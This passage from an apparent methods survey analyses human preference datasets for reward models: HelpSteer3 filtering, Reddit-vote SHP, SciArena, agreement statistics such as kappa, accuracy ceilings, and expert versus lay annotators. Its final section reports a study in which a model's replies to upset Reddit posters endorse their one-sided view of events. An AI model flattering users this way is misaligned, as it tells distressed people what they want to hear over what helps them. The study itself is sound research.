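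The filter probably exaggerates the difference. Two groups of annotators could disagree equally often about which response is better, but one might tend to give scores of 1 and the other scores of 2. With three labels per pair, a split of −1, 1, 1 stays in the data as a tie, but the filter removes a split of −2, 2, 2. The first group's data would then contain many ties, while the second group's would have a gap in the middle of the scale.

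Having annotators from both companies label the same few hundred English pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the companies. The ties don't count in training, so not all 8,063 samples in the Multilingual subset are usable pairs.

### Reddit votes as preferences

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from votes on Reddit, without hiring annotators. Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* reports 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, or topic forums. Each pair contains a question and two comments that answer it, all written by people. The largest subreddit is askengineers, with 62,888 pairs, and the smallest is asksocialscience, with 3,041. SHP also covers law and medicine, which HelpSteer3-Preference does not cover, with 23,287 pairs from legaladvice and 7,219 from askdocs.

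The team chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions, value helpful answers and rely on more than personal experience. They applied the same rules to every subreddit. A post needed a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2, where the score is one plus upvotes minus downvotes. They excluded edited posts, posts from 2023 or later, and comments by moderators or by the person who asked the question.

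The most important rule accounts for when comments were posted. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so a higher score alone doesn't show that readers preferred a comment. SHP counts a comment as preferred only if it has the higher score and was not posted earlier than the other. Suppose comment A is posted at 9:00 and reaches 100 points, B is posted at noon and reaches 40, and C is posted at 15:00 and reaches 60. SHP counts C as preferred to B because C scored higher with less exposure. It leaves out A's pairs with B and C because A's lead might come from its head start.

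(One line of the dataset's documentation has this rule the wrong way round. The rest of the page contradicts that line, as does the description of SHP in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).)

The rule removes one bias but skews the selection of preferred comments. The preferred comment is almost always the later one, so its author could read the earlier answers and improve on them. A good answer that was posted first and stayed on top never appears as the preferred one.

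SHP records the ratio between the two scores but doesn't require a minimum, so a comment with 41 points is labeled as preferred to one with 40. Its documentation suggests training only on pairs with a ratio of at least 2. Even these pairs can be weak evidence, since scores of 4 and 2 qualify with a difference of two net votes. In a busy subreddit, the same ratio might mean 400 points against 200, so a single cutoff doesn't produce equally reliable labels across subreddits.

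### Accuracy across the subreddits

The same team trained two reward models, SteamSHP-XL and the smaller SteamSHP-Large, on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used only SHP pairs with a ratio of at least 2, and at most five pairs per post. Atyun's *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, a copy of the larger model's documentation, reports an average accuracy of 72.8%, but accuracy varied widely between subreddits.

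| Subreddit | Pairs in the test set | Accuracy of SteamSHP-XL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| legaladvice | 1,011 | 80.7 |
| askphysics | 587 | 80.0 |
| askhr | 395 | 77.4 |
| askvet | 224 | 77.4 |
| askdocs | 455 | 72.1 |
| askengineers | 2,638 | 71.8 |
| changemyview | 1,836 | 70.4 |
| askphilosophy | 677 | 69.1 |
| askbaking | 1,544 | 67.4 |

The 13-point gap between law and baking is too large to be sampling error. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, since askengineers and askbaking are two of the three largest subreddits in SHP and both score below average.

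Accuracy may be higher for legaladvice than for baking advice because legal answers are easier to rank, or because the votes in legaladvice are more lopsided. Strongly held preferences are easier to predict, according to Hugging Face's page, which recommends plotting accuracy against the score ratio instead of reporting a single figure. Without such a curve for each subreddit, the table doesn't show which subjects are harder. The figures also leave out about 10% of the test pairs because the text was too long for the model, which may affect subreddits with long answers more.

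The table also deserves some caution because Hugging Face's *SteamSHP-Large*, the documentation for the smaller model, lists the same accuracies for askculinary and askacademia, to four decimal places, as the larger model's documentation. One match could be a coincidence, but two suggest a copying error.

The voters' expertise is unknown, because anyone with an account can vote in askdocs or legaladvice. The labels therefore record which answer readers liked, and the dataset carries a warning that the preferred answer may not be the more factual one. Expectations also differ between subreddits. Readers of explainlikeimfive presumably want a simple explanation, while those of askhistorians expect citations.

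The votes aren't independent either. Reddit shows the current score, and earlier research found that a high score attracts more upvotes. HelpSteer3-Preference avoided this by having annotators label each pair independently.

Forum votes remain popular despite these problems because they are plentiful and inexpensive to collect. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and has between 1 million and 10 million examples. *WorldPM* (2025) also draws on Quora, and pairs answers to the same post that have different net votes.

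*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses four SHP subreddits as separate domains and evaluates the results with SteamSHP-Large. This is somewhat circular because SteamSHP-Large was trained on the same subreddits. A high score means that the answers resemble what the model learned Reddit readers like, and the model ranks only about 72% of test pairs correctly.

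### Votes by researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Chatbot Arena format to questions about scientific literature. A user asks a research question on the SciArena website, a search system finds 30 relevant passages from papers, and two randomly chosen models each write an answer with citations. The user votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad". By January 2026, the site had 20,832 votes on 47 models. About 8% of votes were ties and 3% were "both bad".

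The first voters were 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had used AI tools for literature searches. Many of the engineers were PhD students. All of them had an hour of training before voting.

The site later opened to the public, with weaker checks. Votes count if the user agrees to the terms and passes a statistical test borrowed from Chatbot Arena. The test compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags users whose votes differ too much. This can catch someone who votes at random or tries to promote one model, but it can't establish that a voter knows the subject, and an expert with unusual but well-founded tastes might fail it. The paper gives only one total for all votes, so readers can't tell how many came from the 102 researchers.

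To check the researchers' votes, the team asked a second expert with a similar research background to judge the same answers for 100 questions from each discipline. The team also asked the original voters to judge their own examples again after at least two weeks.

| Discipline | Agreement with a second expert (%) | Weighted kappa | Agreement with own earlier vote (%) | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
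| Natural science | 82 | 0.76 | 94 | 0.91 |
| Healthcare | 87 | 0.82 | 91 | 0.89 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78 | 0.70 | 96 | 0.94 |
| Engineering | 82 | 0.75 | 93 | 0.91 |
| Average | 82 | 0.76 | 94 | 0.91 |

Experts contradicted their own earlier votes in 6% of cases and their colleagues' votes in 18%. If they disagreed only because of occasional mistakes, the two rates would be about the same. Some experts may have remembered their earlier votes, but most of the gap probably reflects stable differences in what researchers want from an answer, which more training or more careful voting wouldn't remove.

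Voters in the humanities and social sciences agreed least with each other but were the most self-consistent, while healthcare voters agreed most with each other and were the least self-consistent. One would expect this if the humanities had more room for legitimate differences of opinion. But with only 100 questions per discipline, the nine-point gap in agreement between the two groups could be due to chance.

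The check on public votes was less rigorous. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 votes, 50 each. They couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. These figures aren't comparable with the researchers' agreement rates, because they judged whether an existing vote was acceptable, which is a more lenient test than whether they would have chosen the same answer.

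Zhao and colleagues also removed formatting that can sway voters. They told the models to write plain text and used another model to strip out any remaining bold type or lists, which are unusual in scientific writing. HelpSteer3-Preference instead instructed annotators to generally prefer answers whose formatting made them more readable.

The team then extended the Bradley–Terry model with features such as length and number of citations. A positive coefficient means the feature makes an answer more likely to win. The team compared the results with those of Search Arena, where people vote on answers from chatbots that search the web.

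| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant or contradict the claim | −0.15 | 0.27 (irrelevant citations) |

Irrelevant citations improved an answer's chances with voters on Search Arena almost as much as good ones did, but hurt its chances on SciArena, where the voters are researchers. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of voters changes which answers are preferred, because researchers are more likely to notice when a cited paper doesn't support the sentence it is attached to.

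SciArena and Search Arena differed in more than their voters. SciArena's models all worked from passages the site retrieved, and their answers had the same plain format, which may have made the citations easier to compare. A language model, o4-mini, also classified SciArena's citations by relevance. Showing SciArena's answers to ordinary Search Arena users would separate the effect of the voters from that of the website.

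## Measuring agreement between annotators

SciArena's researchers agreed with a second expert on 82% of votes, a weighted kappa of 0.76, while the labels in HelpSteer3-Preference have weighted kappas of up to 0.90. The HelpSteer3 figures cover only labels that passed a filter for agreement, and SciArena let voters choose a tie, so the higher kappas don't show that NVIDIA's annotators agreed more than SciArena's researchers did. Comparing two agreement figures requires knowing the formula, the options the annotators had and which labels the team had already removed.

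### Four statistics for one set of labels

Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses and choose A, B or a tie each time.

| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2: A | Annotator 2: tie | Annotator 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| Tie | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items that both annotators label the same way. Here it is 30 + 8 + 30 out of 100, or 68%.

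Some of that would happen by luck. Both annotators choose A 40% of the time, so even if their labels were unrelated, they would both choose A on 16% of the pairs. Adding 4% for ties and 16% for B gives a chance agreement of 36%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.68 - 0.36}{1 - 0.36} = 0.50$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

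In this formula, a disagreement between A and B counts the same as one between A and a tie. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. With the options numbered −1, 0 and 1, the labels differ by one step on 24 pairs and by two on 8, so the average squared difference is (24 × 1 + 8 × 4)/100 = 0.56. For unrelated labels with the same totals, the average would be 1.60.

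$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed squared difference}}{\text{squared difference expected by chance}} = 1 - \frac{0.56}{1.60} = 0.65$$

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It pools the labels of all annotators to calculate $D_e$, so it can handle any number of annotators and missing labels. The researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between categories. With squared distances, $D_e$ for the 200 labels above is 1.608 and alpha is also 0.65. An ordinal version bases the distance between two categories on how many of the assigned labels lie between them. Fleiss' kappa, another common choice for groups of annotators, also pools the labels but counts all disagreements equally.

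*HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the NVIDIA series, used weighted Cohen's kappa instead of alpha. The paper's reason is that its 1,000 annotators rarely labelled the same samples, but this is not a strong argument against alpha, which doesn't need a fixed pair of annotators.

The choice of statistic can make agreement look much stronger or weaker. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. For the same scores, pairs of annotators agreed exactly 57.6% of the time on average, weighted kappa was 0.531 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.350.

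### Ties and lopsided labels

Measured agreement also depends on how a project treats ties. The table below uses the 100 pairs from the example and changes only what happens to ties.

| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third option | 68% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Pair removed if either annotator chose a tie | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Forced choice, made by tossing a coin | 76% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

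Each annotator holds the same opinions in every row. Forcing a choice raises raw agreement but lowers weighted kappa, because some partial disagreements become complete ones.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) required annotators to choose between responses so that they could not stay neutral. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on video reward models, objects that forcing a choice adds noise to close pairs. Both may be right. The HelpSteer2 annotators had also rated each response separately, and when the two ratings were equal, the final preference label still favoured one response in 45.5% of cases. Some of those labels must record real preferences that the ratings were too coarse to show, although three annotators choosing at random would also be unanimous a quarter of the time.

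Kappa also depends on how evenly annotators use the labels. If annotators use two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and raw agreement of 84.3% gives a kappa of 0.69. If they use one of the labels 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and the same raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.13. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which four language models judging legal answers had a lower Fleiss' kappa for faithfulness than for the other qualities, even though they agreed on faithfulness 84.3% of the time.

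Comparing a kappa with a raw percentage is therefore risky. *SoliReward* contrasts a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 for one video dataset with about 89% agreement for another, which used yes-or-no checklists. If 94% of the checklist answers were "yes", two annotators who each answered "yes" at random 94% of the time would also agree on about 89% of the answers.

This problem affects preference labels less because the order of the responses is arbitrary. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the first response in 36.5% of tasks and the second in 41.6%.

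### What filtering does to kappa

If five annotators choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three of them will agree on every pair. A team that keeps only the three closest labels for each pair will therefore have unanimous labels and a kappa of 1, even though the labels contain no information about the responses.

The six-step scale in the HelpSteer preference datasets produces nearly the same effect. Suppose three annotators each pick one of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 at random, and the team drops any response pair whose labels differ by more than 2. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 remain, of which 27 have only positive labels, 27 have only negative labels, and 6 mix −1 and 1. In these 60, the average squared difference between two annotators is 1.47, compared with the 8.6 expected by chance from the spread of the remaining labels, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.83. Dropping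 the six mixed combinations, whose average labels round to 0, raises kappa to 0.86.

Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference at the same stages, so the two can be set side by side.

| Stage | HelpSteer2-Preference | Three annotators choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 | 0 |
| Three closest labels kept, differences above 2 dropped | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| Averages of 0 also dropped | 0.878 | 0.86 |

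Wang and colleagues take the rise from 0.489 to 0.843 as a sign that removing outliers is effective, but it would raise the agreement of random labels to almost the same level. Only the first row shows that the HelpSteer2 annotators were responding to something in the text. The number of lost pairs is also informative, since the rule about large differences removed 10% of the HelpSteer2 tasks but would remove 72% of the pairs labelled by three random annotators. With five random annotators, it would remove none, and the weighted kappa of the kept labels would be about 0.89.

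The ratings in the original HelpSteer2 dataset went through a similar process. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included removing annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The project excluded about half of all annotations.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.896 for General, 0.894 for STEM, 0.897 for Code and 0.857 for Multilingual. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the filter. All four figures lie in or near the range that random labels would reach under the same rules, so we can't tell from them whether programmers agree more than scientists do. The paper also compares them with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but that value leaves out pairs with an average score of 0, which the HelpSteer3 figures appear to include. With those pairs included, the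 HelpSteer2 value is 0.843.

The lower kappa for Multilingual seems to come from its annotators' habit of giving hedged preferences, not from greater disagreement. Kappa compares the average squared difference between annotators with the one expected by chance, which is twice the variance of the labels when annotators use the scale in the same way. The final labels have a standard deviation of 2.04 in General and 1.70 in Multilingual. The kappas therefore imply an average squared difference between two annotators of about 0.87 in General and 0.83 in Multilingual. These figures are approximate because they treat the spread of the final labels as the spread of the individual ones. If the Multilingual labels had been as spread out as the General ones, with the same differences between annotators, their kappa would have been about 0.90.

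Filtering can also affect later research on the labels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test of whether firm preferences in HelpSteer3 are more reliable. The test sets aside one annotator's label and, if the others agree on which response is better, checks whether that label agrees with them. But if two kept labels are both 2, the filter allows only 1, 2 or 3 as the third, so the third annotator always agrees. If they are both 1, the third can be −1, so the third annotator can disagree. The filtered labels would therefore show a link between firmness and agreement even if annotators had chosen at random.

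### Physicians' agreement before correction

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement at an earlier stage in *MedPRMBench*. Their physicians looked for errors in step-by-step medical reasoning, much of it deliberately altered by models, rather than choosing between two responses. For 1,000 of these cases, two physicians worked independently and agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.691.

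Zheng and colleagues calculated kappa before another physician checked the labels and before they filtered the cases. The filter counted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and it removed 1,600 cases from the full set. Computing kappa afterwards would have left out the cases where physicians and models could not be reconciled.

Even so, 0.691 may be higher than the agreement the physicians would have reached without the system's suggestions. Both saw the same suggested error labels and could accept them unchanged, so they would have agreed perfectly if they had both accepted every suggestion without reading it.

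In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked physicians two different questions about the same 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma has two possible recommendations, such as continuing intensive care for a very premature baby or switching to comfort care.

Eight physicians tagged each recommendation as "promotes", "violates" or "neutral" for each of four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. Most cases had two independent taggers and a few had three. On average, two physicians gave the same tag 59.0% of the time, and the ordinal alpha was 0.527. If the three tags were used equally often, 59% agreement would give an unweighted kappa of 0.39. Alpha is higher because 83% of the disagreements were between "neutral" and another tag, and ordinal alpha penalizes these less than disagreements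 between "promotes" and "violates". All eight physicians had helped to build or approve the dilemmas, so they may have shared an understanding of the tags that newcomers would lack.

Another 25 physicians recommended one of the two options in each case, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244. Of the medical tasks, this is the closest to labelling a preference pair. But the low kappa is weak evidence of how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice, because the team wanted cases without an obvious answer. It rejected 60 of 110 candidates, often because medical evidence settled the matter or the conflict seemed contrived.

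| Labels | What each annotator decided | Selected for agreement first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, General | Which response is better, in six steps | Yes | Weighted kappa 0.896 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | The same | No | Weighted kappa 0.489 |
| MedPRMBench | Whether a reasoning step is wrong, given suggested labels | No | Cohen's kappa 0.691 |
| Clinical values, tags | Whether an option promotes, violates or is neutral toward a value | No | Ordinal alpha 0.527 |
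| Clinical values, choices | Which of two defensible options to recommend | No | Fleiss' kappa 0.244 |

Only the two HelpSteer figures are directly comparable with each other, and they differ mainly in the filter. A ranking of domains based on this table would mostly reflect differences in the tasks and in the stage at which each team measured agreement.

### From agreement to an accuracy ceiling

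Annotators' disagreement also limits how well a reward model can do on a test. Suppose each pair has one correct label, meaning the choice that a large panel of the same annotators would make, and each annotator gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$P = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2P-1}}{2}$$

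If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, the error rate $e$ is 0.18 and a single label is right about 82% of the time. The majority of three labels is right when at most one is wrong, which has probability $(1-e)^3 + 3(1-e)^2e$, or about 91%.

| Agreement between two annotators | Single label is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |
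| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Now consider a reward model that picks the truly preferred response with probability $a$. The test counts it as correct when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A perfect reward model has $a = 1$, so its measured accuracy is $1-e$, which is the accuracy ceiling. When annotators agree 70% of the time, the ceiling for a test with single labels is 82%. The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because either of two annotators can make a mistake, while a perfect model makes none. On the same test, a model that is right 90% of the time would score about 75%.

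*TripScore* (2025) applies this reasoning to travel plans, using labels with three options. Its annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was right about 83.9% of the time. A model that matched individual annotators in 60.3% of cases would then match the correct answers in about 69% of cases.

### When hard pairs cluster

The derivation assumes that all annotators are equally reliable, that their mistakes are independent, and that every pair is equally hard. The last assumption is the least realistic, and it makes the estimated ceiling too high.

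Annotators would also agree 70% of the time if they always agreed on 40% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, because they would agree by chance on half of the remaining 60%. A perfect model would then score 70% on single labels, since no model can predict a coin toss. Taking the majority of three labels wouldn't help, because the majority of three coin tosses is another coin toss. The same agreement rate can therefore give a ceiling of 91% or 70% for majority labels, depending on how the disagreements are distributed across the pairs.

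*TripScore* checks its calculation by using the estimated error rate to predict how often three annotators will all agree. The prediction is very close to the observed 59%, but this check has little power. With only two options, the agreement rate between pairs of annotators determines how often three will be unanimous, regardless of how the hard cases cluster. With three options, only the rate at which all three annotators give different answers can still vary. Testing the assumption about clustering requires at least four labels per comparison.

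In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited two groups of five professional designers to rank graphic designs from four image models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The rankings produced 4,320 pairs of images with five votes each. The published vote splits imply that two designers judging the same pair agreed 57.6% of the time. The next table compares the splits with two explanations that fit this agreement rate.

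| | Observed | Every label 69.5% likely to be right | Half the pairs coin tosses, half 77.6% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes split 5–0 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Votes split 4–1 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 36.4% |
| Votes split 3–2 | 46.6% | 44.9% | 46.4% |
| Ceiling for a majority of five | | 83% | 71% |

The version with coin tosses fits better, but other mixtures would too, so the fit doesn't establish that exactly half of the pairs have no better design. Still, a small difference in the vote splits moves the ceiling by 12 points, so an agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how much a reward model can improve.

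Zhu and colleagues calculate two ceilings, 74.1% and 76.7%. They describe the first as how often one designer matches the majority of the other four. However, their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority, so five people tossing coins would score 69%. Comparing each designer only with the other four, and counting a 2–2 split as half a match, lowers 74.1% to about 60%. The small model they trained on the designers' labels reached 61.1%, which is far behind a human designer by their measure but about level by the corrected one.

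### Errors and differences of view

All of these ceilings are calculated as if the minority were wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, an early paper on the subject, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that this is often a mistake. They examined two general preference datasets before any filtering for agreement: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each preference from the gap between an annotator's two ratings. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none. There were firm preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

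Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences rather than errors. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Neither is a mistake, and annotators who disagree about them may just want different things.

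The evidence for "most" is weaker than it appears from the percentages. Three of the researchers labelled the causes of 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately with one another, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also inferred the causes from the texts, and an annotator who chose the short answer about necklaces might have preferred brevity or might not have finished reading the long one.

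Asking the same people to vote again is a better test of Zhang and colleagues' view. The researchers who voted in SciArena repeated their own votes more often than they matched another researcher's, which supports that view for at least one group of specialists.

In *TASTE*, Zhu and colleagues tested whether designers split into camps with incompatible tastes. They looked for circular majorities, in which the designers as a group prefer image A to B, B to C and C to A. These occurred for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21% expected from random rankings. The team concluded that the designers share a weak common taste with individual noise around it. However, the rate was significantly below random for only four of the nine criteria, and the test can miss a split into two opposing camps. If three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and two rank them in the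 opposite order, the three win every vote and no circle appears. In each group, one designer also disagreed most with the others on nearly every criterion. Without repeated rankings, it is impossible to tell whether that designer was careless or had different taste.

The physicians' recommendations in Chandak and colleagues' study had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244, which corresponds to two physicians agreeing about 62% of the time. The ceiling formula would convert this to a 25% error rate. But the team had chosen the dilemmas because both options were defensible, so in most of them neither choice was an error.

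More careful instructions will not remove such differences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large effort to improve preference data with detailed annotation rules, but it still found some preferences to be ill-defined or not universal.

Standard reward models cannot represent disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the ratings in HelpSteer2 and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on which response was better and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When some annotators firmly preferred one response and others firmly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, close to the gap for an agreed preference. A language model trained with such scores would learn to satisfy one side with almost full confidence.

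Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response and is trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. It scored 0.16 higher than standard models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training such a model requires the dissenting labels, which the HelpSteer datasets filter out.

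## Experts and lay users judging the same responses

Designers disagree among themselves about which response is better, and so do physicians. A developer deciding whom to hire also needs to know whether a profession as a whole labels response pairs differently from chatbot users, because specialists charge by the hour while users vote for free.

### What relabelling holds constant

If a reward model scores higher on a dataset labelled by physicians than on one labelled by users, the difference in annotators is only one of many possible reasons. Having physicians relabel pairs that users have already judged rules out most of the others, because both groups have then read the same texts.

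For example, suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure drug. Response A is short and reassuring, while response B warns that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. If the user picks A and a physician picks B, the subject and the quality of the writing can't explain the difference, because both people judged the same two responses.

The physician and the Chatbot Arena voter may still have had different instructions or options. The voter also wrote the question and knows what they wanted to find out, whereas the physician is reading a stranger's question.

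Both groups also have to answer the same question about the texts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same answers to 30 medical posts from Reddit, but the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. A gap between those ratings could come from the raters or from the scales. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) has the same problem. Patients gave physician-written answers average scores of 2.1 to 2.5 for trust, comprehension and emotional tone, while experts gave the same answers 5.00 for accuracy, style and precision, with no variation. The experts' scores seem to reflect a decision to treat the physicians' answers as the reference.

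### Physicians relabel public preference pairs

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 103,575 queries with paired responses from three Chatbot Arena releases and HelpSteer3-Preference. GPT-5.1 selected the conversations in which a responsible answer requires clinical knowledge, leaving 7,034 pairs. Three physicians from a group of 111 then labelled each pair independently. Surgery and internal medicine were the most common specialties in the group.

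The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the others, with an overall kappa of 0.47. Their labels matched the original ones on only 60% to 64% of pairs. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that clinical and lay preferences differ systematically.

Some of the original labels come from HelpSteer3-Preference's paid annotators rather than lay voters. These annotators had to skip requests for medical advice, so most of the 7,034 pairs probably come from Chatbot Arena. The paper gives only one range for both sources combined.

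The natural benchmark for the match rate is how often two physicians agreed with each other. Based on the unanimous and split votes, that is 0.552 + 0.448/3, or about 70%. The gap to explain is therefore the six to ten points between the match rate and this benchmark, rather than the 36 to 40 points between the match rate and perfect agreement.

Ties could explain much of this gap. With only two options, 70% agreement can't give a kappa above 0.40, so the reported 0.47 suggests that the physicians had a third option, perhaps a tie. Chatbot Arena visitors did have a tie option. On SciArena, which uses the same voting format, 11% of votes were ties or "both bad". If a similar share of the original labels were ties and all of them counted as mismatches, the physicians would have matched about 70% of the remaining labels, as often as they matched each other. Lyu and colleagues don't explain how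 they counted ties.

### Noisier votes or different wishes

If the gap is real, users might want the same things as physicians but be worse at recognizing them in a response, or they might want different things. These two explanations call for different remedies.

The error model behind the accuracy ceiling can describe the first possibility if the right label is the one a large panel of physicians would choose. If two physicians agree on 70% of pairs, each one's label is right about 82% of the time. A user's original label that matches a physician's on 62% of pairs would then be right about 69% of the time. The majority vote of five equally reliable users would be right about 82% of the time, so a developer could replace one physician with five users.

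If users consistently prefer different responses than physicians do, the majority vote of 500 users would match the physicians' judgments no better than the majority vote of five. It might match them worse, since more votes make the users' shared preference clearer.

Several lay votes on each pair would help tell the two cases apart. Under the error model, two users should agree on only about 57% of pairs. If they agreed much more often than that, while still matching physicians on 62%, they would probably be applying a standard of their own. The 57% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which they aren't. A Chatbot Arena pair normally has one vote, so the relabelled data can't show which case applies.

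### Writers and general readers

Creative writing is the clearer case. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, along with 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) followed the same instructions to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors.

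Both groups then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. Three of the writers and 19 general readers judged each of 150 pairs, and no writer judged a pair containing their own excerpt. In a further test with 30 of the authors, the team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works and repeated the comparison with 21 general readers per pair. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The percentages for the prompted models are derived from the paper's odds ratios.

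| Comparison | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, fidelity to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, fidelity to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The two groups lean in opposite directions on the quality of the prompted models' writing. If general readers shared the writers' taste but made random mistakes spread evenly over the pairs, their figure would lie between the writers' 27% and 50%. It is above 50%, so they seem to have a different taste, though a weak one. Their kappa for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the writers, and two general readers would agree only about 55% of the time. A single general reader's vote therefore provides almost no information about a pair, although 19 votes can reveal a lean.

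After the fine-tuning, the two groups mostly agree. Both now prefer the AI text, and the gap in their quality judgements shrinks from 30 points to 12, though the fine-tuned test covers fewer authors, so the two figures come from slightly different material. The choice of who labels a pair therefore matters more for some responses than for others. Experts and users who disagree about an old chatbot's answers may not disagree about a new one's.

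The experts' preferences may also reflect more than the quality of the prose. These writers were judging work by people with the same training, and they may have disliked some excerpts because they sounded machine-written. They chose an excerpt less often when AI-detection software gave it a high score, while general readers' choices were much less related to the score. The software flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If experts mark down whatever sounds like a chatbot, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to do the same, which could be useful but isn't the same as learning to recognise good writing.

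### Endorsement that lay raters miss

When experts and lay users disagree about creative writing, neither group is obviously wrong. Disagreements about emotional support are harder to judge, because a reader can like a response for something that would worry a therapist. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts by people who were upset, once with no role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. The team examined whether each response endorsed the user's view of events, for example by agreeing that a colleague was entirely to blame.

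Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the responses, and 94 American adults coded a pool of 90 that included those 60, with about three lay ratings per response. The trained annotators agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters also marked 18 of these (60%, with a confidence interval from 42% to 75%). The lay majority marked endorsement in 14% of the cases where both trained annotators found none.

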